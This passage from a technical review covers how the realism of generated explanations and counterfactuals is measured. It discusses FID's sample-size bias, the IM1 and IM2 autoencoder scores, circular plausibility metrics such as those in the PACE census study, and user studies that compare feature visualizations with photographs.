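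FID also depends on the number of images. Even a perfect generator gets an FID above zero, because the means and covariances are estimated from limited samples. Inception's embedding has 2,048 features, but a covariance estimated from $n$ images can show variation in at most $n-1$ directions. With 500 images, the generated set seems not to vary at all in at least 1,549 directions. If the features were independent with variance 1, each of those directions would add 1 to the distance from an unlimited set of real images. Real features are correlated and mostly vary much less, so the actual error is far smaller, but it still raises the FID of small samples. FIDs from different papers are comparable only if both used the same number of images and the same feature network.

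Hvilshøj and colleagues couldn't use Inception in the normal way because their images were only 64 pixels wide, so they took the features from a network identical to the one they were explaining. They found that tiny, adversarial-looking changes could score well. They suggest that the feature network may filter out such changes, or that the changes may not affect the means and covariances.

Farid and colleagues note that split FID reduces this problem. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), by contrast, defines realism as similarity to the original images and measures it with FID. An unedited photograph is perfectly realistic by that standard, so the benchmark has to measure separately whether the edit changed the intended attribute.

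A classifier trained to separate generated images from photographs can judge one image at a time. Geirhos and colleagues trained one on images made with Olah and colleagues' simple priors, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. An accuracy of 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. This is a strict test, because the classifier may rely on differences that no person would see.

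### Scores from autoencoders

Two measures called IM1 and IM2 also apply to single counterfactuals. They come from *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) and use autoencoders, which tend to reconstruct familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. Let $AE_p$ be an autoencoder trained only on the original class, $AE_q$ one trained only on the target class, and $AE$ one trained on all classes. For a counterfactual $c$,

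$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\lVert c - AE_q(c)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c - AE_p(c)\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\lVert AE_q(c) - AE(c)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c\rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. If the squared reconstruction error is 4 with the target-class autoencoder and 8 with the original-class one, IM1 is about 0.5, which suggests that the image now looks more like the target class. IM2 measures whether the target-class autoencoder and the general one agree. In one example, the general autoencoder reconstructed a counterfactual for a handwritten 5 as a clear 5, so the edit evidently hadn't gone far enough. Its IM2 was 0.15, compared with 0.12 for a better counterfactual.

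Some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, so IM1 can differ between target classes for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Hvilshøj and colleagues also found that tiny changes can get undeservedly good scores, presumably because they add little to an autoencoder's reconstruction error whether or not it reproduces them. On more complex images, neither measure clearly separated three very different methods. Each team usually trains its own autoencoders, so even a difference in how they normalise pixels can make scores from two papers incomparable.

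The two measures can also contradict each other. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) compares a new method with CFPROTO, the prototype-guided method from the 2019 paper. The new method had the lower IM2 in 62% of cases, but the lower IM1 in only half. In two illustrated cases, IM1 was much better for the CFPROTO counterfactuals even though they looked less realistic, which the paper treats as a failure of IM1. The comparison on IM2 isn't neutral either, because the new method's training includes an autoencoder loss.

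Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two alternatives that use extra classifiers. Their oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier labels the same way as the explained network. Adversarial changes often exploit one particular network, so many should fail this test, though some will fool both. The Label Variation Score measures how much a counterfactual changes the predictions of classifiers for other attributes. For example, adding makeup to a face may reasonably change the prediction for lipstick, but it shouldn't change the prediction for smiling. This score works only for labelled attributes.

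### Methods scored by what they optimise

A good score is weak evidence that explanations are realistic if the method optimises a similar quantity. DeepInversion matches the means and variances of the explained network's features, and FID compares feature means and covariances. An FID computed on that same network's features will therefore tend to favour DeepInversion over a method that matches something else.

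Yue and colleagues' validation score is partly circular for the same reason, since GNNInterpreter maximises two of the score's three factors. An extreme case is *Output Similarity*, a measure in the catalogue of the German research institute DFKI. It counts a counterfactual as plausible if the explained model's output for it is close to the model's output for at least one real example of the target class. An adversarial image would count as plausible if the model labelled it as confidently as a real one.

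Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested how much of a plausibility score comes from its definition. They used a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They wrote rules for realistic changes, under which age and sex stay fixed, education moves by one level at most, occupation follows a list of permitted moves, and weekly hours change by no more than ten. PACE searches only among changes that obey these rules. The table gives results for 1,000 people. Three of the competing methods are simplified versions of published ones.

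| Method | Predictions changed | Counterfactuals that obey the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| C-CHVAE-style | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |
| Wachter-style | 13.1% | 0.8% |

Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge that PACE achieves perfect plausibility by construction. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the search, they ran PACE and two random searches on 200 people and restricted all three to results that followed the rules. All three reached 100% plausibility. The random search that drew only permitted candidates changed 29.5% of predictions, exactly as many as PACE. They did not rerun DiCE or the other competitors this way, but the result shows that the rules account for PACE's plausibility score.

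The plausibility score stayed perfect when the researchers widened the set of permitted moves, because the definition of "plausible" widened too. An exhaustive search changed 82.7% of predictions under the looser rules, up from 24.0%.

They therefore also measured the average distance from a counterfactual to its five nearest training examples, which doesn't depend on the rules. It was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for unconstrained search. This measure is better evidence, but it also favours small changes, because every search starts from a real person's record. PACE changed 1.24 features on average and random search changed 1.67. PACE also succeeded for far fewer people, possibly those for whom a small change was enough.

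### Generated images against photographs

Photographs are realistic by definition, so they make a good standard for generated explanations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants looked at reference images that activated one channel of Inception-V1 strongly or weakly. The references were either photographs or images generated with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then guessed which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

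The ten participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance (50%). They were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found photographs more helpful to both experts and laypeople. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs.

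This task gives photographs an advantage, because participants can match one photograph to another without understanding what the channel responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task where such matching helps less. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a square in each of two copies. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible, and participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. One might expect generated images to do better here, because they can isolate a feature such as a dog's eye, while a photograph usually shows the rest of the dog too.

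The experiment had five groups of 50 people. Those who saw generated images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs scored 66% to 67%. Without any reference images, accuracy was 60%. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers also repeated the main comparison from 2020 with online participants, and photographs again helped more.

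Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the 2020 task in a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with nine networks and 767 units. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than generated images for every network, with an accuracy of about 80%. This was true even for an adversarially trained network, although its generated images were more helpful than those from the ordinary version.

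The earlier test photographs were those with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers also used test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy then fell almost to chance with generated reference images and dropped sharply with reference photographs. Evidently, neither kind of reference image helps much in predicting how a unit responds to less extreme inputs.

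The generated images in these studies came from simple priors, so the results may not apply to newer methods. Experiments on newer methods have mostly compared generated images with one another. Fel and colleagues' study of MACO had no group that saw photographs. The 58 volunteers in Görgün and colleagues' study of VITAL rated only generated images, as did the raters who preferred EnergyDPS. These experiments therefore don't show whether a better prior closes the gap with photographs.

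### Looking real and being useful

In the experiment with covered squares, photographs raised accuracy by only six or seven percentage points over no references, although they are fully realistic. Photographs blurred everywhere except around the most important patch looked less natural but helped about as much. In Augustin and colleagues' user study of counterfactuals, participants called Blended Diffusion's images realistic more often than DVCE's, but found them meaningful less often.

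Bender and colleagues argue that a low-quality counterfactual that clearly shows what a classifier uses is more useful than a polished one that doesn't. They measure usefulness by gain, the share of errors that retraining removes, partly because people who are asked for their opinions may favour explanations that match what they expect.

Their results on the Square dataset show that methods with the same type of prior can differ in how useful their counterfactuals are. SCE, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME, all used the same type of diffusion model, but only SCE's counterfactuals helped to remove most of the classifier's errors. Retraining with FastDiME's counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse.
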